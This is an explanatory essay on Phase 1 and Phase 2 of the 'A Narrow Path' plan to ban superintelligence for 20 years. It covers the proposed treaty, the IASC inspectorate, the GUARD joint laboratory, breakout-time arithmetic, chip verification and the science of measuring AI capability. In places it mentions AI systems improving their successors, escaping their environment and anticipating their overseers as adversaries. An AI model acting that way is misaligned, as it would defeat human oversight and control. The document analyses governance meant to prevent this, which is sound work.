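# The later phases of "A Narrow Path": international AI institutions and controlled transformative AI

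## What the plan is and where its later phases begin

*A Narrow Path* is a plan for avoiding human extinction from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in every area and that nobody knows how to control. Andrea Miotti, who founded and directs the non-profit campaign group ControlAI, published it for policymakers in October 2024 with his colleagues Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. They propose banning superintelligence for 20 years, building international institutions to maintain the ban, and using the time to learn how to build powerful AI that remains a tool.

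*A Narrow Path* asks how to respond if AI carries a risk of extinction. It seeks a response that would solve the problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable, with countries acting together instead of one forcing its terms on the rest. It reports finding no other plan that tried to answer this in full. The following year, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, still counted it among the few plans for a halt with enough detail to assess.

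The plan depends heavily on this supposition, but "A Narrow Path" argues for it only briefly. One reader on LessWrong, the discussion forum where its authors posted their summary, checked the factual claims in the introduction and judged that about half had proper support, which the reader thought normal for advocacy. Another objected to the statement that AI companies describe superintelligence as a matter of "when" and not "if". The sources cited for that statement are hedged, and one is a personal essay by an Anthropic employee. These complaints about the premise are fair, and someone who doubts the extinction risk has little reason to want a 20-year ban. But the complaints don't address the design of the later phases, and someone who accepts the risk still has to ask whether the proposed institutions would work.

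### Three phases, each resting on the one before

In "A Narrow Path", Phase 0, Safety, consists of laws and institutions that countries should adopt immediately to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Phase 1, Stability, adds a treaty, an inspectorate and a joint laboratory to keep the national bans in place despite rivalry between states and secret projects by rogue ones. Phase 2, Flourishing, is the scientific work of building powerful AI that people can control.

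Miotti explained the order of the phases in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He said the first step is to stop development, because nobody can control a superintelligence and whoever built one first would lose along with everyone else. But a stop in one country would not last, because a government that restrains its own companies while others rush ahead will soon question whether to continue. Phase 1 is meant to remove that pressure, so that researchers could work on controllable AI without a less careful competitor overtaking them.

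The phases would not work in a different order. A joint laboratory that opened before any ban would be another competitor in the AI race. But this order also means that any weakness in an earlier phase carries over to the later ones. If the national bans fail, Phase 1 has nothing to stabilise and Phase 2 never gets the time it needs.

The later phases inherit three prohibitions and a licensing system from Phase 0. First, AIs may not improve other AIs. This rule covers what "A Narrow Path" calls "found systems", which developers grow by mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. Miotti's example of a breach is GPT-4 giving considerable help with the development of GPT-5. Second, developers may not build AIs that can break out of the environment in which they run. Third, they may not deploy "unbounded" systems, whose limits they cannot state in advance. For example, the maker of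 a network that reads cancer scans can say with confidence that it will not hack a computer, but the maker of a general chatbot usually cannot. Developers also need a licence for systems above certain levels of compute, the computing power used in training. Miotti regards the first two prohibitions as necessary for everything else, because an AI that can improve itself or escape makes any other limit worthless.

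### Why 20 years

Miotti names a figure partly because planners then have to ask whether, with all the measures in place, nobody would build superintelligence for that long. He likens this to working through a mathematical proof, as opposed to having a general feeling that a policy helps at the margin.

The rest of the reasoning is about how slow governments are. Within the period they would have to pass safety laws in every major AI country, reach a global agreement, set up robust institutions and lay the scientific foundations for controllable AI. Miotti thinks they could do all this in less than 20 years, but he adds a margin because planners habitually underestimate how long such work takes and because missing this deadline would be fatal. In 2024, "A Narrow Path" estimated that superintelligence might arrive in three to 15 years. The low end followed a blog post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's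 chief executive, and the high end allowed for a slowdown in which adding compute stops producing gains and progress has to come from better algorithms. Miotti did not think the choice between them mattered much, since even five to 10 years is a tight deadline for a government.

These reasons support a long ban, but only weakly support a length of exactly 20 years. Miotti agreed when the interviewer, Gus Docker, suggested that the ban should in principle last until the control problem is solved, and that the number mainly gives people something to rally around. The figure is therefore best read as a minimum, and nobody has calculated how long the science will take.

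The phases are ordered mainly by which depends on which, and they overlap in time. The treaty and much of the science have to fit within the 20 years that Phase 0 provides, so governments cannot wait for one phase to end before they begin the next. Miotti wants some Phase 2 work, such as measuring AI systems against human workers, to start immediately.

### What the authors would forbid and what they hope to build

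Miotti defines superintelligence as AI that is smarter than any human, or than most humans combined, across a general range of tasks. The second standard is much higher than the first. A system slightly better than the best person at each task would meet the first but might fall far short of the second. Both standards require generality, so a program that beats everyone at only one task is not a superintelligence in this sense.

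Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to automate much human labour and research, but kept as a tool under human control. This definition concerns what people can do with a system and whether they stay in charge, while the other concerns how capable the system is, so the two are not points on one scale.

The first example is a far more powerful version of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures. Miotti imagines a successor that covers most of chemistry and biology, is superhuman in its field and could transform medicine. It would not act on its own, and its developers could say with fair confidence what it will not do, as long as nobody connects it to other tools. Miotti counts it as permitted and expects controllable transformative AI to look much like it. Because such a system could still help a malicious user design a new pathogen, "A Narrow Path" calls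 for limits on the spread of powerful AI even after researchers have solved the control problem.

Now take a general agent that does research as well as a person. By the letter of the definition this is not superintelligence, because it only equals a human. Miotti nevertheless places it in "danger territory", and the argument goes like this:

- People are able to do AI research.
- An AI as competent as a person could therefore do it too.
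- Machines work much faster than people.
- Such an agent could then help build a better successor, which would build a better one still, at a pace that people could not follow.

In practice, the plan therefore draws the line below superintelligence, roughly where a general system matches a human. Under the Phase 0 licensing rules, for example, regulators would treat an AI that outperforms remote workers at their own tasks as though it had crossed a compute threshold, however little compute its developer had used.

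*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) uses a different test, whether a system combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, and reaches the same answers. The bigger AlphaFold has a great deal of intelligence but little autonomy or generality, whereas the research agent has all three. This test makes it easier to see why the agent is a problem even before it surpasses anyone.

Systems that fall between the two cases are harder to classify. Miotti describes transformative AI as a tool for automating anything that people want automated. It is hard to see how a set of narrow systems like AlphaFold could do that. Most office work requires a system with broad abilities, and AI research is itself a kind of office work. Miotti replies that a general system can be acceptable if its developer can demonstrate limits on it, for instance by showing that a model has never seen any chemistry data and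 has not learned chemistry some other way. He thinks this is possible in principle but conceded in 2024 that nobody had done it. For general systems, then, the line between forbidden and permitted depends on a science that Phase 2 is supposed to produce.

Developers can also cross this line gradually. Miotti acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up their own engineers, and would leave borderline cases to the courts. On LessWrong, one reader predicted that a ban on AIs improving AIs would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that their definition of found systems excludes nearly all ordinary software. Another reader pointed out that it still covers almost every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. Both are right. The rule covers most of what people now call AI but restricts only its use to improve AIs, which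 is the use AI companies have most reason to want.

### The proposals of 2023

Much of the design is older than the plan and began with rules based on training compute. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which special rules apply. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found such thresholds in most of the international proposals made since 2023. The thresholds serve as a first filter because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and because the chips used for training are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can find and count them. The filter becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If a new method trains the same model with a tenth of the compute, a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP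 allows models that once needed $10^{25}$.

In October 2023, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposed a single international laboratory that would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium everywhere else. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with human-level ability across most tasks, though the term has no settled definition.) Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set size (the paper suggested $10^{24}$ FLOP) and would check one another's compliance.

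Researchers at the laboratory would begin by trying to build models about as capable as GPT-4 that they could understand and prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly make the models more capable. If they failed, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, which the consortium could share with all its members at almost no cost. General-purpose systems would follow once the narrow ones had gone well.

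Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged that one central laboratory might do safety research more slowly than many independent ones, and they considered a network of fewer than 10 laboratories as a compromise. They also acknowledged that some safety research is dangerous. For example, if a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller and more intelligible model leaked, it could make the largest opaque models far stronger. They did not try to show that governments would agree to their proposal.

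That autumn Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, combined the laboratory with a global cap on compute. Developers could carry on as before below a "danger threshold", but above it they would have to give regulators positive evidence of safety. Only MAGIC could operate above a higher "moratorium threshold", again $10^{24}$ FLOP. *Taking control* also contains an early version of the phased approach. One leading country would impose a national cap and build the means to shut down dangerous systems in an emergency. It would then draft a treaty, which most of the major AI powers would sign within 12 months of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. No such treaty followed. *A Narrow Path* appeared a month before that deadline, with a timetable of two decades instead of one year.

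Miotti and Wasil also drafted the treaty. Its main provision is a ban on developing AI above an agreed amount of compute, as Wasil's post *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* explains. States would also prepare emergency plans, protect whistleblowers, promise to avoid an AI arms race and negotiate an agency to enforce the treaty. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute threshold. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the draft set the threshold at $10^{21}$ FLOP, a thousandth of the moratorium figure in *Taking control*.

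The draft treaty does not exempt MAGIC from the compute cap, and a commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps* welcomed this. The commenter argued that the cap is needed because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, which is as true of an international consortium as of a company or an army. This is a strong objection to an exemption, because a monopoly helps by removing the pressure to hurry but does not teach anyone how to build AGI safely.

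The 2024 plan keeps the privileged international laboratory, the compute thresholds, the sharing of benefits and the progress from national rules to a treaty. In *Taking control*, MAGIC would have set and enforced the cap from which it alone was exempt, whereas the new plan assigns inspection to the International AI Safety Commission and research to GUARD. The new plan also relies less on compute thresholds. The MAGIC paper proposed to deal with better algorithms mainly by continuing to lower the threshold, while the new plan adds rules on self-improvement, escape and unbounded systems that apply regardless of how much compute a developer uses.

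The third change is in the goal. MAGIC was to be the world's only AGI project, and its proposers noted that some people used "AGI" to mean superintelligence. GUARD's goal is transformative AI, not the superintelligence that the ban is meant to prevent. It would still do research that private companies may not, so the commenter's objection still applies.

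## Phase 1: the treaty, the inspectors and the joint laboratory

The national bans of Phase 0 will last only if each government believes the others are keeping theirs. Phase 1 sets four conditions for sustaining the bans. The most dangerous AI must not proliferate, an international structure must oversee the rules, countries must be able to verify one another's compliance, and those that cooperate must benefit.

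The case for non-proliferation starts from the claim, which Miotti made on the Future of Life Institute podcast, that every additional holder of a dangerous system multiplies the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The yearly risk is then about 0.5% with five holders and about 63% with 1,000. This calculation leaves out defenders, who with wide access could use the same systems to find and fix weaknesses. Miotti thinks one or two bad actors are enough to ruin things for everybody, which is more convincing for an engineered pathogen than for hacking, where defenders can patch the vulnerability.

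"A Narrow Path" also assumes that each new holder of the technology puts more pressure on the others to abandon restraint, and that no government can see into another's data centres. A promise to hold back is therefore worth little without inspection. Inspection lets members check whether others are complying but gives nobody a reason to comply, so the plan adds a reward for joining.

This reasoning is more persuasive to a government that wants restraint and fears that others will cheat than to one that thinks it can win. Miotti replies that the alternatives are worse, because a country that could not persuade its rivals to stop would have to force them, and forcing a nuclear power risks nuclear war. He cites the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Biological Weapons Convention and the widespread bans on human cloning as evidence that states can agree on such things. States have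 given up valuable technologies before. However, the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so it is a precedent for a shared ban but not for the verification that Phase 1 needs.

### Limits now or surveillance later

Miotti rejects the objection that a body able to stop anyone on Earth from building superintelligence would need authoritarian powers. He says that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard either, and few people regard that as tyranny. He also argues that the real threat to privacy is delay. As long as only a few large data centres can produce dangerous AI, inspectors can watch those and leave everyone else alone. If every household had technology as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, preventing catastrophe would require far more surveillance than today.

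This directly affects open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces). Anyone with a copy can run the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Miotti therefore considers publication untenable above a certain level of danger, though he did not say in the Future of Life Institute interview where that level lies. He also said he understood people who oppose such limits because they fear global surveillance.

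He is right that publication is irreversible, which is a good reason to decide before a dangerous model is released. The promise about privacy is weaker, because it holds only as long as dangerous models need a big data centre. If better algorithms let them run on a small cluster of chips, inspectors will have many more places to watch, even if nobody publishes model weights. Early limits would then have only delayed the need for surveillance, perhaps by many years.

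### The International AI Safety Commission

The inspectors would work for the International AI Safety Commission (IASC), which is modeled on the IAEA, the agency that checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IASC would monitor stocks of compute and check that each country has a licensing system and has the Phase 0 prohibitions in force. Countries would also monitor each other, so that none had to rely on the IASC alone.

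Compute takes the place of uranium in this comparison. Both have civilian and military uses, and both are physical, so inspectors can count them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that several favour controlling chips much as states control nuclear material.

The same review lists ways in which AI differs from nuclear technology. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from early on, and AI changes faster than institutions usually respond. There has been no AI equivalent of Hiroshima to make governments agree about the danger. A trained model can also leak or be published, after which guarding the chips that trained it achieves little, a problem with no nuclear equivalent. Miotti adds that a nuclear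 weapon does nothing until a person uses it, while an AI agent acts and can anticipate its overseers as an adversary would. Some of the researchers Hatz covers are more hopeful. One argues that verifying an AI treaty need not be harder than nuclear verification, provided inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance.

Even a perfect copy of the IAEA would have the IAEA's limits. Miotti says the agency works pretty well, but its inspectors need the host state's cooperation. Iran suspended that cooperation in July 2025 and resumed it under an understanding signed in Cairo in September (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2026), while repeatedly threatening to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Inspectors can raise the alarm, and a state's refusal to admit them is itself a warning, but someone else has to act on it.

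Fairness may be a bigger obstacle than detection. After the Second World War the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to make American dominance permanent. An AI treaty could look similar. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%, and a limit on the size of each data centre would not change that share. According to the same study in Hatz's review, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting the spread of weapons. Miotti claims that a comparable situation already exists, since everyone loses if anyone builds superintelligence. The treaty has a basis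 like the NPT's if Washington and Beijing both believe this, but otherwise it will look more like the Baruch Plan.

ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation concerned with technology and security, thinks financial regulation is a better model for an AI treaty than civil aviation, the usual comparison. After the 2008 financial crisis, states kept control of their own banking rules but agreed on shared standards for the few banks whose failure would endanger the whole system. Governments would give up less control under a treaty of this type, but supervision would stay with national authorities, which would not satisfy a government that distrusts its rival's authorities.

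### Breakout time

In nuclear policy, breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb once it decided to break the rules. Miotti wants the same kind of figure for AI. The plan would limit the total computing power of every data centre and the size of individual training runs. He described the limit as "pretty high" but gave no number. Anyone who broke the rules would have to bring in more chips illegally and would still need years to train a forbidden model.

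The calculation is simple. If a forbidden model takes $C$ FLOP to train with present methods, the data centre performs $R$ useful FLOP per second, and algorithms have since become $g$ times as efficient, the breakout time is

$$T = \frac{C}{g \times R}$$

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from the plan. With no algorithmic progress ($g = 1$), a model that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP takes $10^8$ seconds, or about 3.2 years, to train in a data centre that delivers an effective $10^{18}$ FLOP per second. If algorithms become three times as efficient, training takes about 13 months. If the operator also doubles the number of chips, it takes a little over six months.

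Whether 13 months is enough depends on how quickly others notice and respond. It is too short if inspectors visit once a year and governments then need six months to agree on a response, whereas 3.2 years would have been ample. The treaty could restore the 3.2 years by cutting the limit to a third, but a limit on data centres is harder to lower than a threshold for training runs. Regulators can lower a threshold by rewriting the rule, and Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. Lowering the limit on a data centre that is already full also requires removing machines.

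The most serious technical objection to Phase 1 is that monitoring large data centres does not easily stop algorithms from improving. A commenter on the summary of *A Narrow Path* called this the plan's primary weakness. Gus Docker, the podcast's interviewer, raised the related problem that developers can also get better results by using more compute for inference, that is, by running a finished model for longer on each question. A threshold for training compute does not count the compute used for inference.

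Miotti replied that inference compute challenges the system without invalidating it, because the plan also bans self-improvement and escape and tests AIs against remote workers. The limit on data centres also helps, more than he claimed, because it restricts how much inference a site can do as well as how much training. The ban on AIs improving AIs should also slow algorithmic progress by removing the fastest researchers, though human researchers could carry on. A rival draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict dangerous AI research too.

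The remote-worker test is less useful against deliberate violations, because regulators can test only existing models that someone has shown them. It would catch a licensed company whose new method worked better than expected, which is probably the more common case, but it would miss a secret project. The treaty relies on breakout time to guard against secret projects, and that time shrinks with every algorithmic improvement that becomes public.

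### What inspectors could verify

Miotti said in 2024 that governments could introduce the limit on data centres immediately, using in-person inspections. In the longer term, he hoped chips would report how much compute a training run used and whether the operator had a valid licence. He expected this to give more visibility than inspectors have ever had over nuclear material.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 such mechanisms and largely supports the first claim. On-site inspections, electricity monitoring, trade data analysis and cloud companies' existing billing records are usable now. Checking a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers should be possible soon, at an estimated cost of under $1 million over several years. All of these have gaps. For example, electricity use alone doesn't show whether a data centre is training AI or running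 a climate simulation. Software that recognises training from a data centre's activity has reached 95% accuracy, but only with cooperative operators.

The second claim is much further from reality. According to Ansari, the mechanisms that a treaty needs most are the least mature, including on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. On-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then another four years to become sufficiently widespread. The total of five and a half to eight years fits into a 20-year ban, but its first years would pass without metering. Ansari also warns that hardware controls depend on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips, which may no longer be the case by the time the controls are developed. Trust also takes time to build, and Anthropic has pointed out that verification regimes such as the one for the Intermediate-Range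 Nuclear Forces Treaty took decades, in a statement quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

Ansari recommends that this hardware be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces, as with the IAEA's methods. It need not be tamper-proof. This standard fits the idea of breakout time, because both are meant to warn other countries while they can still act.

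In its early years, then, the IASC could count chips with reasonable confidence but could tell much less about what they were computing. Counting chips is enough to enforce the limit on data centres, but not the prohibitions that Miotti considers most basic, on AIs that improve other AIs and AIs that break out of their environment. To find out whether a company used one model to design the next, inspectors would need access to the company's records and staff, and probably whistleblowers.

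Miotti thinks none of this should delay the treaty, because the political decision comes first and major governments find the means once they have decided to do something. The IASC could begin with simple inspections, but a government deciding whether to sign will want to know what the inspectors could detect in the first five years.

### GUARD and the reward for joining

The Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD) is meant to reward countries that sign the treaty. It would be a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, and would conduct more advanced AI research than private companies could legally do. Once its researchers had proven a result safe, these countries would receive it. Miotti wants GUARD to have the kind of security that states use for national secrets. He also thinks a country that shares in a joint effort has less reason to start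 its own, which could cross the line into superintelligence on purpose or by accident.

Docker tested this with the example of Nigeria, whose government might expect the economy to grow faster outside the treaty, with powerful models and no restrictions. He asked what GUARD could offer instead. Miotti answered that Nigerians would die along with everyone else if superintelligence went wrong, and that Nigeria would get GUARD's results, which could help with scientific problems and automate some labour.

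Docker then asked whether Nigeria would really get them, since fundamental advances in AI are usually dual-use and the most valuable results might be the ones GUARD could not safely share. Miotti agreed that this was a problem, which would arise even with his example of a stronger AlphaFold. He suggested that GUARD could release some results openly and share others only with the governments of participating countries.

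This is a sensible answer, but it leaves Nigeria with a promise whose value it cannot judge in advance. From outside, a refusal on safety grounds looks the same as a refusal by members who want to keep an advantage. GUARD could sometimes avoid this problem by sharing a product, such as a vaccine, while keeping the model that designed it. In *Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, the futurist David Wood (2024) argues that a treaty should guarantee a substantial share of the benefits to countries that give up some of their own AI ambitions. Such a guarantee would need rules on who decides what is safe to share, and a way to appeal those decisions.

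The NPT rests on a similar exchange of restraint for peaceful benefits, and Alexis Cudey argues in BASIC's *NPD Brief* series that states increasingly treat the parts of that bargain as separable. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in the more than 1,500 written submissions before one of the international AI meetings of 2026, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Finished results from GUARD would not by themselves give governments the ability to produce such results at home.

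Another problem is that countries have to accept the limits when they sign, but GUARD can share benefits only after it has proven something safe. For general systems, that proof depends on the science of Phase 2. Narrow scientific tools, which the 2023 MAGIC proposal would have shared first, could fill part of the gap. The benefits also matter most to countries like Nigeria, which have little frontier AI to give up and whose signatures matter least. The United States and China have a great deal to give up, and they would be sharing results they might otherwise have kept to themselves. A commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps* suspected that a clause on distributing benefits globally would put some countries off.

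GUARD's privileges also raise the same objection as MAGIC, that an international laboratory knows no better than a company how to build such systems safely. Tight security reduces the risk of theft without removing it. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and according to Hatz's summary, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from his study of that period that key AI ideas would leak at a similar rate even under the same level of security. Wood notes that supposedly secure biological laboratories have a long history of leaks, and would rather forbid certain experiments until they are clearly safe. An earlier treaty proposal by Tolga Bilge, who co-wrote the plan, contains a rule of this kind. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, only a joint laboratory could train models above $10^{23}$ FLOP, and nobody could go above $2.5 \times 10^{25}$. A similar ceiling for GUARD would answer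 much of the objection, though it would have to come down as algorithms improved.

Another reader suggested that GUARD should sell shares and subscriptions, as AI companies do, to win the industry's support and work faster. This would restore the commercial pressure that the laboratory's monopoly is supposed to remove.

### How the design might fare in China

In 2025 one analyst looked for ways the plan could fail given China's political economy. The analysis deals mainly with Phase 0, but it matters for Phase 1 because the IASC would rely on national licensing systems and would have to judge whether they work.

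"A Narrow Path" proposes national regulators independent enough to shut down projects and even dissolve companies. The analyst considers such independence unrealistic in a one-party state, where regulators answer to political and industrial priorities. Enforcement would also fall largely to local governments, which gain from investment and prestige and may protect a successful local company. During China's campaign against air pollution, which began in 2013, enforcement in some industrial provinces improved only after the central government sent its own inspectors. China's incentive to comply may also weaken as it learns to make its own chips and depends less on foreign ones.

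The suggested changes would keep the treaty but have it require competence, transparency and verification instead of independence. China's civil nuclear sector, where IAEA inspectors work alongside agencies under party-led ministries, shows that this can succeed. International bodies could offer local authorities training and equipment, which would also let those bodies see what was happening locally. Member countries should receive benefits early, including access to advanced chips, senior roles at GUARD and a commitment to share the gains from any very profitable AI. Countries that leave should face sanctions.

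These are good suggestions, and most of them would improve the plan for every country. But stronger central control helps only while the central government wants to comply, as the analyst recognises. An offer of chips also becomes less attractive as China's own industry catches up. Ansari describes a similarly narrowing opportunity for hardware controls, so a late treaty would lose both a means of verification and an incentive. The analyst also thinks that the United States and its leading AI companies may currently be a greater obstacle than China.

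## Phase 2: the conditions for building transformative AI

Phase 2 is the research that would let GUARD build transformative AI and keep it under human control. The summary of *A Narrow Path* lists its parts as a science and metrology (measurement science) of intelligence, safe-by-design engineering, and other foundations. Miotti gave the reasoning in his Future of Life Institute interview.

Miotti starts from ordinary engineering, where bridge engineers calculate how much weight a design will carry before construction and set the permitted load well below that. If people knew how much intelligence turns a system into a superintelligence, they could likewise set a limit below that level, with a safety margin, and build anything under it. To do this, they would need a unit of capability, the value at which danger begins, and a way to predict from a design how capable the finished system will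 be. They have none of these, so Miotti wants the science developed before anyone builds the system.

Developers could make a system safe by capping its capability or by restricting what a capable system does, and Phase 2 covers both. With a theory of intelligence and a science of measuring it, people could predict how capable a system will be. Developers could keep the system within limits by specifying exactly what it must and must not do and by engineering it to be safe by design.

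### Measuring and predicting intelligence

Miotti defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals, and regards it as a physical phenomenon that people can learn to measure. For now they have only intuitions, such as that a mouse is more intelligent than a flower and a flower more than a rock. Nobody can say whether an AI system is at the level of a cat or a dog. Similarly, people could tell hot from cold but had no clear measure of temperature until a few centuries ago, when experimenters drew up scales and could then make precise predictions.

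Thermometers are older than thermodynamics, which suggests that measurement can start before there is a theory. But temperature is a single quantity, and intelligence may not be. A single number would describe AlphaFold badly because it is superhuman at one task and useless at most others. Regulators may need a separate scale for each dangerous ability. These scales would also be harder to calibrate. Experimenters could mark their thermometers by freezing and boiling water, but nobody can safely let an AI escape human control to find the point at which that happens. A theory would have to locate that point in advance. Until one exists, the plan uses human performance as its reference, which people can at least measure.

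Docker asked whether scaling laws already do the job. These are formulas that researchers fit to past training runs. A simple version is

$$L = L_0 + \frac{a}{C^{b}}$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $L$ is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, $L_0$ is the error that no amount of compute removes, and $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from smaller runs. A developer can use the formula to work out how far the error will fall with 10 times the compute. What the developer wants to know is what a model with that error can do, and the formula doesn't contain this. Miotti's complaint is that companies expect a bigger model to be more powerful but can't say at what size it will match a human programmer or become good at persuasion.

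The constants also depend on the training method. Miotti gives the example of the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which led developers to get large gains from the same compute by training smaller models on more data. Unlike laws in physics, scaling laws have no theory that explains why they hold and where they stop holding.

A theory that connected design to ability would also be dangerous. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) argues that deeper understanding gives people more power both to improve the world and to damage it. A researcher who could predict ability from a design could also search for designs that get more ability out of each chip, which would shorten the breakout times on which Phase 1 relies. Governments could publish the measurement methods, which inspectors need, and keep the theory inside GUARD, but the treaty would then depend on GUARD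 keeping it secret.

### Whether theory has to come first

Docker doubts that progress works in this order. He says inventors usually tinker, sell a product, watch it fail and improve it, and the theory comes later, as it did with the steam engine. Miotti agrees that companies can build AI without a theory, because they are already doing so, but his concern is safety. People can learn from a factory explosion or a plane crash, but nobody can try again after a failure that kills everyone. He compares this with the first atomic bombs, whose makers worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and could check by calculation because they understood nuclear physics.

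Miotti adds that some later bombs were far more powerful than their makers expected and spread fallout widely. This example partly weakens his argument, since the makers had a good theory and still underestimated the bombs' power. A science of intelligence would also need wide safety margins.

Miotti's reply also depends on the premise that one failure could affect everyone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* takes the opposite view, that AI is a tool like electricity and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Readers who accept this will expect AI accidents to stay local and see no reason to treat AI differently from steam power. But anyone who thinks there is even a modest chance of an unrecoverable accident should side with Miotti.

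Miotti's better answer is that researchers don't have to choose between experiment and theory, because they can start with experiments on existing systems and build up to a theory. Trial and error works as long as the errors are small, so researchers can use it freely on weak or narrow AI. They need a theory to predict when lessons from those systems will stop applying to the next one.

### Comparing AI with remote workers

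Miotti wants experiments to replace today's benchmarks, which he calls brittle. Developers optimise their models for a benchmark, and sometimes train them on its contents, until the scores approach the maximum and reveal little. He doesn't think harder exams solve this, because they show which AI is ahead but not how any of them compares with people. He would give AI systems the same tasks as remote workers and record where they fail. Policymakers could then learn whether a model can do, say, 80% or 90% of a salesperson's work.

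A year after the plan came out, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) introduced a benchmark close to this idea. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it consists of 240 real projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional produced, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5%. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3%.

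The index covers self-contained freelance projects, so it is little guide to jobs that depend on colleagues or long relationships with customers. The index is also hard to turn into a legal limit. The plan would regulate any AI that outperforms remote workers, but freelancers differ from one another, so 41.3% is close to human level if a second professional would match the first on only half the projects, and far from it if the second would match the first on 95%.

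METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, uses time instead. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers.

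Both measures are based on human work, as Miotti wanted, so his 2024 remark that AI has no yardstick is now partly out of date. But both apply only to models that already exist. People can extend the trend, and at METR's rate 27 hours would become about 270 within a year, or nearly seven working weeks. That is a forecast for the best model at a future date, not a prediction of what a company's next training run will produce, which a safety limit requires. The Center for AI Safety published Fable 5's score alongside the 8.3% scored by another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, and nobody could have worked out one from the other.

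AI progress has surprised even specialists who follow the trends. David Dalrymple, then director of a British research programme on provably safe AI, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected.

Even good forecasts would leave two further problems. First, a model can become more capable after its training has ended if it is given better scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through a project. The Center for AI Safety used better scaffolding when it tested its newer models. Second, these scores measure typical performance, while an inspector has to worry about rare successes. A model that can design a pathogen once in 100 attempts would score poorly on either measure.

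### Specifying and proving safe behaviour

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a more basic limit of testing, which is that evaluators can ask a model only a finite number of questions. One unsafe answer shows a problem, but safe answers provide little confidence about the questions nobody asked. Skilled people who try to provoke bad behaviour can't try everything either. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was still issuing guidance on gaps in frontier evaluations (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

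The alternative is to write down precisely what a system must and must not do, and then prove that it complies in every case. Imagine a computer that controls the pump for a water tank. The specification is that the water must never rise above 100 cm. The pump adds at most 4 cm a minute and nothing else adds water. Once a minute the computer reads the level, and it runs the pump for the next minute only if the level is 95 cm or lower. The proof takes three steps:

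- If the level is 95 cm or lower, it will be at most 99 cm a minute later.
- If the level is between 95 and 100 cm, the pump stays off and the water cannot rise.
- A tank that starts at or below 100 cm will therefore never go above it.

This argument covers every water level for as long as the tank exists, whereas even thousands of tests would cover only some levels. A neural network could even control the pump, provided someone proved that it always switches the pump off above 95 cm.

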